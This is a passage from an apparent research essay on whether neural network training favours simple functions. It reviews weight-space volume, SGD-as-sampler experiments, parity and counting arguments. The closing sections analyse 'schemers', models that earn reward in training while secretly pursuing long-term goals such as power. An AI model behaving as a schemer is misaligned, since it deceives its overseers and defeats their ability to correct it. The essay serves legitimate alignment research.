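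The proof uses a compiler that converts programs into weights. Part of the transformer simulates a universal machine, and extra tokens before the input hold the program. The prior then gives weights that encode a program of L bits a probability of 2^(−L), and all other weights zero. This proves that something like the universal prior can be built into a transformer, but not that ordinary transformers have it. The additive constant can also exceed the differences in program length that a forecast relies on.

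Shaw and colleagues also developed a version that gradient descent can optimize. It gives weights a shorter description when they cluster around a few values. They tried it on parity, training transformers on sequences of zeros and ones and then testing them on longer sequences. One transformer started from weights they had compiled by hand, and the others from random weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the model in bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer sequences |
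|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The good solution clearly scored best on the objective, since it was about 3,000 times shorter than the one that training found, but training from random weights did not reach it. In Kaarel's parity example, gradient descent has trouble fitting the data at all, whereas these networks fitted the training data perfectly with a solution that was far from the simplest. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a small network that only had to return its input. Its weights did not separate into the tight clusters found in the hand-built solution.

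A single algorithmic task doesn't show how often this happens in large models, but it does show that one can't infer what training produces from the minimum of the objective, even when the objective is designed to be close to K. The theorems about weight norm and circuit size don't establish what training produces either.

### Volume in weight space

A measure based on volume avoids some of this difficulty, since it takes into account every setting of the weights and not only the best one. Bushnaq gives a bound for a learner that starts with equal probability on all weights within some large box and updates on the data by Bayes' rule. Let w* be any setting of the weights in the box. After N examples,

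expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w* + Nε + C(w*, ε).

C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. It has the same role in this bound as program length has in Bushnaq's bound for programs of fixed size. For example, if one setting in 2^100 matches w* to within 0.001 bits, the learner's total expected loss over 10,000 examples is at most 110 bits greater than that of w*. The bound doesn't require later inputs to resemble earlier ones, so it still applies when a network encounters situations absent from its training data.

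For a network that gives definite yes-or-no answers, C is −log₂P(f), which sampling experiments estimate. The bound therefore holds whatever the network's bias, even if the network has none. Calling functions with a large volume simple would be what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, unless one can show separately that they have short programs.

Volume also appears in singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where different weights can give the same function. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space in which the average loss is within ε of the best possible. For small ε,

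−log₂V(ε) ≈ λ·log₂(1/ε).

The learning coefficient λ is the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves. In a regular model, where every weight makes an independent difference, λ is half the number of weights, so *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes it as an effective count of parameters.

Two models, each with two weights between −1 and 1, show how λ can be smaller. Suppose the correct output is always zero. If the model adds the contributions of its weights, the loss is w₁² + w₂², and the settings with a loss below ε form a small disc that fills πε/4 of the space, so λ is 1. If the model multiplies its weights together, the loss is (w₁w₂)². One weight can take any value as long as the other is close to zero, and λ is 1/2. With ε = 0.0001, the settings with a loss below ε make up about 0.008% of the space in the additive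 model and 5.6% in the multiplicative one.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) proves that a model and its data can be encoded so that, with enough data, the excess length of the encoding depends on the local learning coefficient, which measures volume near one setting of the weights. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the learning coefficient λ is the smallest of these local values among the settings with the lowest possible loss.

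But the local coefficient depends on both the function and how the network computes it. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) embed the codes of Turing machines (simple models of a computer) in a continuous space of weights. They find that two algorithms with the same outputs can have different geometry around them, so Bayesian learning can favour one over the other. K(f) is the same for both because it depends only on the function.

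Bushnaq also points out that V(ε) averages over the training inputs, whereas C requires a match on all inputs. This matters for forecasts about goals. In the example of the gold coins, networks with either goal contribute to the same V(ε), so λ can't show which are more common. C would distinguish them, but Bushnaq doesn't know how C behaves in real networks, or whether the sampling methods used to estimate λ would work for C.

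### Bushnaq's two conjectures

Bushnaq then asks whether Bayesian learning with networks is nearly the same as Bayesian learning with programs of limited length, time and memory. This would require two of his conjectures to be true.

The first claim is that a learner that uses programs never does much worse than one that uses a network. Its additional loss would be at most the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture, plus small terms for limited precision. Bushnaq thinks that something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network. If so, a function with a large volume would also have a fairly short program. Like the upper bound on P(f) from the sampling literature, which is much the same, this allows functions with short programs to be rare.

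The second conjecture is the converse, that a learner that uses a network never does much worse than one that uses programs. If so, a short program would guarantee a large volume. Someone needs that guarantee to argue that a model is likely to have the goal "get gold" because the program for it is short. Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

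He thinks the conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. He tried to prove it for these architectures and found it harder than he expected, because the unused weights must not interfere with the calculation, whatever their values. Padded programs meet this condition automatically. Musat's negative result does not settle the conjecture, because a uniform draw from a box makes almost all the weights nonzero, and Musat leaves that case open.

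Bushnaq's attempts at a proof kept producing a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length. Even a modest factor would matter when comparing two functions. If it were 1.5, and ignoring additive constants, a function with a 100-bit program could have a C from 100 to 150 bits, and one with a 120-bit program could have a C from 120 to 180 bits. The function with the longer program could therefore fill more of weight space.

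## Whether gradient descent selects what random sampling of weights would select

Bushnaq's conjectures and the sampling experiments of Louis's group are about networks with randomly drawn weights. In practice, networks are trained by gradient descent, which starts at one point in weight space and moves downhill, so it could reach functions that random draws almost never produce. A bias in random networks is useful to a forecaster only if trained networks have it too.

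### The sampler hypothesis

Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that a training run ends with the function f, given that it starts from random weights and reaches zero error on the training set S. The hypothesis is that

P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P(f) / P(S) for every function f that fits S,

where P(S) is again the probability that random weights fit S. The right side is the result of drawing weights at random, discarding every draw that gets a training example wrong, and counting the functions that remain. If only two functions fit the data, and random weights produce the first nine times as often as the second, about nine in ten training runs should end at the first.

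Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give an informal reason to expect gradient descent to favor the same functions as random sampling of weights. Training reaches a function f when it starts from weights whose downhill path leads to f, and the set of such starting points need not be as large as the region of weights that compute f. But if the regions for different functions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, other influences on the path would have to be enormous to make training favor the functions with smaller regions. They see a parallel in evolution, where naturally occurring RNA molecules tend to have the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

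Another argument comes from physics. Random batches add noise to every step of SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that if this noise were equally strong in all directions and at every point, SGD would follow the Langevin equation, which describes a particle jostled by heat. With the right amount of noise, it would eventually visit each setting of the weights with its Bayesian probability. But the case for the hypothesis still depends on measurements, because SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and Mingard and colleagues caution that reaching those probabilities may take prohibitively long.

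### Testing it on classifiers

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 other images, so about 10^30 functions fit the training data. They trained the network a million times from different random weights and recorded the function each time. For comparison, they used the theory of infinitely wide networks to calculate how often randomly sampled weights that fit the training data would produce each function, and drew a million functions from that distribution.

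The trained networks had an average error of 1.88% on the 100 images, and the sampled functions had 1.61%. Functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each set, and a function's probability under training typically differed from its probability under random sampling by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues also found strong, though sometimes looser, correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. Four other optimisers gave similar results on the digits.

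The agreement is impressive because both methods concentrated on the same few functions, even though the average function that fits the data has a probability of only about 10^(−30). But a factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, so a forecast that depends on a difference of two or three bits between functions would require a closer match. With a million runs and a million draws, the comparison also covers only functions with probabilities of roughly one in a million or more. Mingard and colleagues can only conjecture that training follows the same pattern for less probable functions.

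Their definition of a function matters even more for forecasts about goals. Two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 ordinary test images, whatever they do with other inputs. In the gold coin example, a network whose goal is gold and one whose goal is gold coins would count as the same function, so even perfect agreement between gradient descent and random sampling would not show how often training produces each goal.

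### Where the agreement weakens

When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the digits' training labels with random ones, the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for sampled functions. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of random draws but only 24.3% of training runs, so about three-quarters of the runs ended at functions that sampling had not produced.

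Their explanation is that noisy labels weaken the bias, so no small set of functions dominates by volume and the details of gradient descent's path affect the outcome more. If this is right, the hypothesis is least reliable when the competing functions have similar volumes.

The optimiser's settings also affect the error. With one common optimiser and loss function, networks trained on 32 digits at a time had an average error of 1.13%, against 2.67% for networks trained on 512 at a time. Making the steps four times as large reduced the error with 512 digits to 2.14%. With squared error as the loss, larger batches were better. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, because even the worst of these networks generalises far better than a typical function that fits the data. But an effect that more than doubles the error rate is large enough to matter when comparing two particular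 functions.

Mingard and colleagues later studied networks with seven binary inputs and again found that training and random sampling of weights gave functions similar probabilities. This test doesn't depend on infinite-width theory, because such small networks can express few enough functions, but it comes from the same group.

### Searching without gradients

Drawing random weights until a set fits the training data avoids the infinite-width approximation. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried this method, which they called "guess and check", and Pattern Search, which improves the weights without computing gradients. With few training examples, both methods reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the shape of the loss landscape can explain generalisation without a special bias of gradient descent.

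Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets. A random function fits 16 yes-or-no examples about once in 65,536 draws, and each further example doubles the expected number of draws. The conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* show guess and check on 16 digits from two classes, while Pattern Search handled up to 1,000 images in ten classes.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and attributed the similar performance of SGD and guess and check to poorly chosen starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero and training nearly stops. With these starting weights, SGD reached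 83.6% test accuracy, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not affect its classifications.

Peleg and Hein then used SGD to further train networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted all 16 images. This improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess and check. Adding layers generally helped neither method and often made both worse. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to the architecture.

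These results conflict with the sampler hypothesis for small training sets, but they may be compatible with the close match on 10,000 digits. Mingard and colleagues found that the correlation between training and sampling became much tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. With few examples, many functions fit, and the path gradient descent takes can determine which one it finds. Nobody can test this on 10,000 digits by guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data, because the probability of a fit was about 2^(−2,050) in the earlier estimate.

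### What theorists have proved

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random sampling can be much worse than gradient descent. It studies a network that multiplies several weight matrices to produce one matrix, which should match an unknown target matrix given only a few measurements of the target. The target has low rank, so a few of its rows determine all the others. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has rank one and its first three entries are 1, 2 and 3, the fourth must be 6.

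In a very wide network of this kind, random weights produce a table whose entries are almost independent. Keeping only the draws that match the first three entries therefore reveals almost nothing about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as width increases, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Their theorem applies to units for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, such as tanh units, but not to ReLUs. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent generalises well on such problems. Alexander and colleagues also prove that in networks without nonlinear units, adding layers improves guess and check until it is perfect.

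*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network with w units per layer and d layers explains the data, and we draw random weights for a larger one with W units per layer and D layers. The larger network can reproduce the small one if w units in each layer have roughly the right incoming weights, with those from the extra units near zero. The extra units then cannot affect the output, so their own incoming weights can take any value. This restricts only about wWD of the W²D weights. If w is 10, W is 1,000 and D is 10, that is about 100,000 out of ten million.

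Since so many weights are free, networks that reproduce the small one fill a relatively large volume. Madhow and Wang deduce that a randomly drawn network that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about

w·d·W·D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. With the numbers above and d = 3, the bound becomes useful when n is well above 300,000, even though the network has ten million weights. The proof shows that good generalisation doesn't always require gradient descent. It does not show that gradient descent picks the same functions, and its measure of simplicity is the size of the smallest suitable network, not the length of a program.

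### What training learns first

Training happens over time, unlike a random draw of weights. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews evidence that SGD learns simple functions before complex ones, including work by Rahaman and colleagues on spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies before high ones.

Suppose the target is the sum of a slow wave and a fast one, and that training halves the error in the slow wave every 10 steps and the error in the fast wave every 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, less than a thousandth of the error in the slow wave remains, compared with 93% of the error in the fast wave. If training stops at this point, the network computes a much smoother function than the target.

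Spectral bias therefore makes the functions that training favours depend on when training stops. But Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks also favour low frequencies, so training and the prior often favour the same kind of function, and spectral bias does not by itself refute the sampler hypothesis.

The order in which a network learns features can also have lasting effects, because a feature learned early may remove the error that would have driven the network to learn another. With the usual loss for classification, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. When this probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the contribution shrinks by a factor of 500. A second feature that predicts the same labels then has little effect on the weights.

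Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examined this competition with artificial data in which several features could predict the label. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs when it uses that feature alone. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simplest feature separated the classes, while the classes alternated in five bands along each of the other features. Another dataset had one feature with five bands and several with seven.

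They then scrambled some of the features and measured how often a trained network ranked a random member of one class above a random member of the other. This figure fell to 0.5, which is chance, when they scrambled the simplest feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the others. The networks had relied entirely on the simplest feature, and adding more of the complex ones did not change this. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines this preference and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

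Kolmogorov complexity doesn't easily explain the preference for five bands over seven. If the bands are evenly spaced, the two programs differ in only one number, so they have almost the same length. The results therefore support an extreme bias towards simplicity as Shah and colleagues measure it. They don't show whether the path of training causes this bias, since that would require comparing the trained networks with random ones that fit the same data.

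Weight decay might also change these preferences, because it favours small weights throughout training. Musat's theorem links small weights to short programs in one kind of looping transformer, but only for the best possible network. Peleg and Hein deliberately trained without weight decay, so their comparison cannot show whether weight decay moves SGD closer to random sampling or further from it.

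### How the favoured feature changes with the amount of data

The preferred feature may also depend on the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict the change by treating a network as a compressor. Using a feature has a fixed cost of L bits to describe the model and a further cost of D bits for each example, which reflects how much worse its predictions are than the best possible. The total for N examples is

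L + N·D,

and the network should use the feature with the lowest total.

Suppose, for instance, that a picture's background has L = 100 and D = 0.2, while the shape of the animal in it has L = 1,100 and D = 0. The background has the lower total with fewer than 5,000 examples. At 5,000, both totals are 1,100 bits, and with more examples the shape has the lower total.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits. They trained networks from random weights, on datasets of different sizes, to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably, and a watermark at the edge of the image could provide further information to a network that memorised many patterns. To see which feature a network used, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

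As the theory predicted, networks switched from colour to shape as the data increased. In another setting, they switched from shape to the watermark once they had enough examples to learn its patterns. Increasing the number of patterns delayed this switch. Across all configurations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory predicts abrupt switches, whereas the networks changed gradually.

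These results contradict the rule that training always selects the simplest feature. More data can lead a network to a more complex feature if that feature predicts better. But in the gold coin example, both goals fit the training data perfectly, so D is the same for both and the prediction depends entirely on L. More data of the same kind never changes which goal has the lower total.

Marty and colleagues measure L by training a network on a feature in isolation and adding up its excess loss on new examples until it has learned the feature. They use this sum instead of program length, so a feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. This makes the theory testable, but it also makes L depend on the architecture and the optimiser. The experiments also do not distinguish SGD from random sampling, because a Bayesian learner whose prior gave each feature a weight of 2^(−L)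 would switch at about the same points.

### Parity

Kaarel's parity problem shows how far ease of learning can diverge from Kolmogorov complexity. Each input is n random bits, and the label is +1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. Listing the positions in the subset adds at most about n bits to a program that computes the label.

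Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the network's errors correlate with h(x), the effect of a small change in that weight on the output for input x. The hidden subset influences this adjustment only through the correlation between h and the correct labels. There are 2^n possible subsets. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated and behave like perpendicular axes. By the same rule as Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of h with all 2^n parities add up to the average of h²:

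Σ_T (average of χ_T(x)·h(x))² = average of h(x)²,

where χ_T(x) is the label that subset T would give to x. With a fixed total to divide among 2^n subsets, the correlation with a typical one is only about 2^(−n/2) times the size of h.

For 40 bits, this is about one part in a million. A batch of B examples has a relative sampling error of about 1/√B, so the signal would stand out only in batches of about a trillion (2^40) examples. For 100 bits, the signal is about one part in 10^15. So until the network comes close to the solution, its gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct.

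Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable phases of matter*, find the same obstacle when networks have to reproduce a distribution of bit strings instead of labelling them. In a simplified case, the target consists of all strings of n bits with an even number of ones, each equally likely. The model produces the same strings but flips each bit with probability r, and training should reduce r to zero. Any group of fewer than n bits looks like coin tosses in both distributions, so only the parity of the whole string distinguishes them. The model gives each even string the probability

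(1 + (1−2r)^n) / 2^n.

When n is 50 and r is 1/4, the term (1−2r)^n is about 10^(−15). The loss is then almost flat, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Kumar and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers on the error checks of quantum codes. Each error flips two checks, so the number of flipped checks is always even. On a 7 × 7 grid, a convolutional network failed to learn this rule when the error rate was above 10.9%.

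Kumar and colleagues note that their argument does not apply to very small batches or samples. Other theorists have shown that SGD can in principle imitate a much wider class of learning methods in those cases. The difficulty is also smaller when the hidden subset has only a few positions, because there are far fewer possibilities to distinguish. But a short program does not guarantee that ordinary training on many bits will learn a function. Nor is one necessary, since networks can memorise large sets of images with random labels, which have no short program.

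Parity is stronger evidence against equating a network's simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity than against the sampler hypothesis, because random networks with a bias towards low sensitivity also rarely compute parity.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Mingard and colleagues, Peleg and Hein, and Marty and colleagues all trained networks from random weights. But forecasts about the goals of AI systems usually concern language models that begin reinforcement learning with weights already trained on a large body of text. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely.

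For such a model, P(f) is no longer the obvious prior. The closest equivalent would be the probability that a random change to the pretrained weights produces f. A function that is extremely rare among random networks might be common near these weights, and the earlier experiments do not measure how common it is there. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of some complex features, so that a network can learn them from fewer examples. They draw this implication from their theory and did not test it.

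The formula also assumes a fixed training set S and counts the functions that fit it. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's behaviour helps determine its training data, and training often stops before the model earns the maximum reward. If a pretrained model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a certain strategy on each attempt, the chance that it tries the strategy at least once in 10,000 attempts is only about 1%. Training is therefore very unlikely to reward that strategy directly, however short its program is.

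A direct test would be to fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model with different random batches and record how often each behaviour appears on inputs unlike those in training. Experimenters would then make random changes to the same pretrained weights, keep the changed models that earn a reward similar to the fine-tuned copies, and compare how often each behaviour appears in the two groups. The random changes would have to be large enough to alter behaviour but small enough to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, so the result could depend on the size chosen.

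## Counting arguments about the goals a trained network will have

Counting arguments leave out the path that training takes and are based only on which kind of model is most common among those that would do equally well in training. Carlsmith says in *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)* that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this reasoning.

### Many goals for schemers, few for other models

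*Scheming AIs* considers models that plan in pursuit of goals and understand both that they are in training and what the training rewards. A schemer is one that cares about what happens after the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to earn reward. It earns reward now because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Other models might earn as much reward for different reasons. A "training saint" directly pursues the goal that the reward specifies, such as getting gold coins. Another might care about the reward itself, but only within the episode. A third might pursue some other goal, such as getting gold, that happens to produce the same behaviour in training.

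The counting argument is that more goals are compatible with scheming than with the alternatives, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, a model that simply acts on its goal has to value gold coins or something close to them. A schemer could value paperclips, stamps or the number of prime-numbered houses in the next century, since any of these goals would give it the same reason to collect gold coins for now.

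Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and finds a "hazy" version more convincing: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The hazy version doesn't require all goals to be equally likely, but it also doesn't determine how much weight is substantial. Carlsmith's own estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals, trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He calls this a gut judgement, and it also reflects considerations against scheming, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

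### Christ, Luther and Pascal

Evan Hubinger gave an earlier version in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he is committed to doing whatever is written in it. Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who argued that belief in God is a prudent bet, follows it to avoid punishment. All three behave the same way, so God cannot tell them apart by watching them.

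Hubinger says there is essentially only one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly God's values. There are more Luthers, since there are several equivalent Bibles to point to, and far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything in the long term. Specifying some Pascal should therefore take fewer bits than specifying a Christ or a Luther.

He also gives what he calls a slightly more concrete version of this argument. Suppose a model consists of knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. All three kinds of model need much the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ mainly in their objectives. Christ's objective has to specify everything the developers want, and Luther's has to identify the right source of instructions. Pascal's can be any simple long-term goal, so it stays short however complicated the developers' wishes become.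 This version compares the simplest member of each class instead of counting members. Hubinger justifies this by arguing that, under a simplicity prior, the simplest member approximates the weight of the whole class well.

Both versions apply only if training ends in much the same place whatever path it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' experiments comparing SGD with random sampling. But he also cites contrary evidence from a study in which researchers fine-tuned many copies of the language model BERT on the same data, and some of the copies generalised in completely different ways. For cases where the path matters, he has a separate argument for scheming, based on the order in which a model learns things.

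### The same argument applied to memorisation

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope give a parallel argument with a false conclusion. On this argument, we should expect training to produce networks that memorise, because more functions are compatible with memorising than with generalising. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that merely memorises its training data can do almost anything on other inputs.

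Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(99,999,008) functions fit the training data. On average, these functions answer about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, or one in 19,999. The fraction of these functions that get more than half right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on such data generalise.

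Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that networks can compute functions that generalise badly. The experiment rewarded networks for doing poorly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training data correctly, but their accuracy on new data was below 53%, little better than chance. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many of the bad networks were close to the path it took through weight space.

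This is decisive against any argument that treats all functions that fit the data as equally likely. That assumption fails because random weights produce some functions vastly more often than others, as the experiments by Louis's group had already shown. But whether training favours schemers remains open, because a bias away from memorising could be a bias towards scheming, away from it, or neither.

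### Was it reasonable to expect memorisation?

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that giving some weight to memorisation was reasonable before the evidence came in. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith thinks we should give a substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant, which would be 91% if we counted every restaurant equally. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting would have misled us about what Bob did for leisure, but it isn't clear that we should now be confident he avoided Chinese food.

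The analogy supports the hazy argument as a guide for someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes, but we do know something about what SGD favours. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count. He asks the critics to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people argue that a preference for simplicity would favour schemers.

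Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence of this kind. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when subtle cues indicate that it could succeed. Carlsmith answers that a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. However, the experiments on sensitivity and frequency measured a network's outputs, so a constant goal would not make a schemer's function smooth in their sense. The greater difficulty is that those experiments used short bit strings and grids of numbers, and nobody has shown what counts as a small change of input for a language model that reads about its own deployment.

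They also construct a parallel to the simplicity argument. A memorising network could do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favour it. Carlsmith objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a quite different function does not seem simple. Program lengths in the addition example support his objection, since a program that stores 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits for them, while a program that adds needs a few hundred bits in most languages.

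Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, agreed with Belrose and Pope that the strict counting argument is very weak, but he considered the hazy one weak evidence rather than "no evidence". Belrose replied that it is fine to describe a negligible amount of evidence as none. Barnett also thought the essay was too confident in putting the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. He found it more plausible that scheming would arise because developers accidentally reward it.

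The counting argument is still used. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says an AI might pursue something other than what its training aimed at because there are many ways to do well in training. Critics answer with an experiment that Hubinger also describes. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in only a few per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this, even though a vast number of strange policies would still have matched those episodes.

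Defenders say that this success doesn't carry over to models that can scheme. The video game agent had no understanding of its training, so moving the coin exposed its mistake. A capable schemer's best strategy, whatever its long-term goal, is to give the answer that training rewards, so no training task conflicts with its goal. This is a good reason not to expect the same remedy to work on a schemer, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

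### What the arguments count

The result of a count depends on what we count. Belrose and Pope mention a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with sides up to a metre long. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, half the cubes should have sides of at most half a metre, but if we treat all volumes as equally likely, only an eighth should. Both calculations follow the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

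A count of goals has the same problem. We could split the goal of making paperclips into a separate goal for each colour of paperclip, which would increase the number of schemers. But we could also split the goal of helping people according to how much weight it gives to each person's wishes. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. They don't accept this proposal, but they argue that the counting argument would fail even if it were right, because an AI's goals are a way of describing patterns in its behaviour and do not explain that behaviour.

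Carlsmith disagrees with them about goals. He points out that when a person buys a flight to New York because she wants to go there, the explanation refers to a goal she represents to herself. If future models plan in this way, their goals could explain their behaviour too. But this would not mean that all goals are equally likely, since a goal might be easier to learn if it closely resembles something the model already represents.

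Counting functions fails because of the memorisation argument, and Hubinger accepts this. In the discussion of the essay, he says that the counting arguments he likes have always been about settings of a network's weights. One participant found this hard to reconcile with his claim that there is only one Christ, because many settings of the weights give the same function. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk. He said he would be happy to count over the actual weight space, but "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively".

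Volume in weight space would be the right quantity to measure if gradient descent selected functions in proportion to P(f). But measuring it for schemers would require a way to recognise a schemer from its weights, and enough random draws to find capable models at all. One reply in the discussion notes that the relevant measure is the distribution from which engineers draw the initial weights, so the calculation would no longer depend on indifference. The remaining option is to count programs, which Hubinger uses to explain why counting does not predict memorisation.

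### Counting programs

A program's share of all strings depends only on the number of bits it fixes, according to the padding derivation. Suppose a program for a straight line takes 100 bits, and one that memorises the points on the line takes 200, plus 50 more to specify what it does elsewhere. There are 2^50 memorising programs, one for each way of filling in the 50 bits, but their combined share is only 2^(−100) times that of the line program.

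This is why some defenders call counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. In their example, the string "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that contains only the shorter string reads whatever random bits come next as its goal. Leaving the goal unspecified makes the program simple, and it also means there are many schemers, because different random bits give different goals.

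The argument about memorisation does not refute this version. But the count now relies on the bridge premise, and the fact that networks generalise does not establish that premise.

Suppose, though, that the bridge premise is true. Let m be the number of bits that every schemer needs in addition to what all capable models share. A particular schemer also needs a program for its goal g, so its weight is about 2^(−m−K(g)). The weight of all schemers together is

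W = 2^(−m) · Σ 2^(−K(g)), over every goal g that leads to scheming.

The programs for goals are self-delimiting, so the sum is at most 1, even if there are infinitely many goals, and W is at most 2^(−m). If a single non-schemer needs n bits in addition to what all capable models share, its weight is about 2^(−n). The odds of a schemer against this non-schemer are then at most

2^(−m) / 2^(−n) = 2^(n−m).

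The odds in favour of a schemer are at most 2^15 (32,768) to one when m = 30 and n = 45, and at most one to 32,768 when m = 45 and n = 30. Only the two lengths differ between these cases, and the list of possible goals is the same.

The bound can rule out a schemer, but it can't establish that one is likely. When m is 45 and n is 30, no variety of goals can make up the 15-bit difference. When m is 30 and n is 45, the odds in favour of a schemer reach 32,768 to one only if nearly every string of bits that could follow the first 30 describes a goal that leads to scheming. If instead the simplest such goal takes 20 more bits and the others add little, the sum is about 2^(−20), and the odds are 32 to one in favour of the non-schemer.

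Hubinger presents a similar argument using variables instead of numbers. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. It takes *l* bits to specify that an objective is long-term, and *b* more to specify a particular one. He considers the case in which *l* is less than *a* but *l* + *b* is greater than *a*. The simplest schemer then takes more bits than the simplest aligned model, but he concludes that schemers are still more likely, because the bits after the first *l* can be anything.

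In this case, counting adds something to a comparison between the simplest members of each class. It can add at most b bits, and the full b only if the remaining bits can be almost anything. If only one continuation in a thousand gave the model a goal that motivated it to do well in training, schemers would lose about ten bits. Hubinger says one could contest the assumption that l is less than a. He thinks a is probably greater even than l + b, but he presents this as a separate argument about simplicity.

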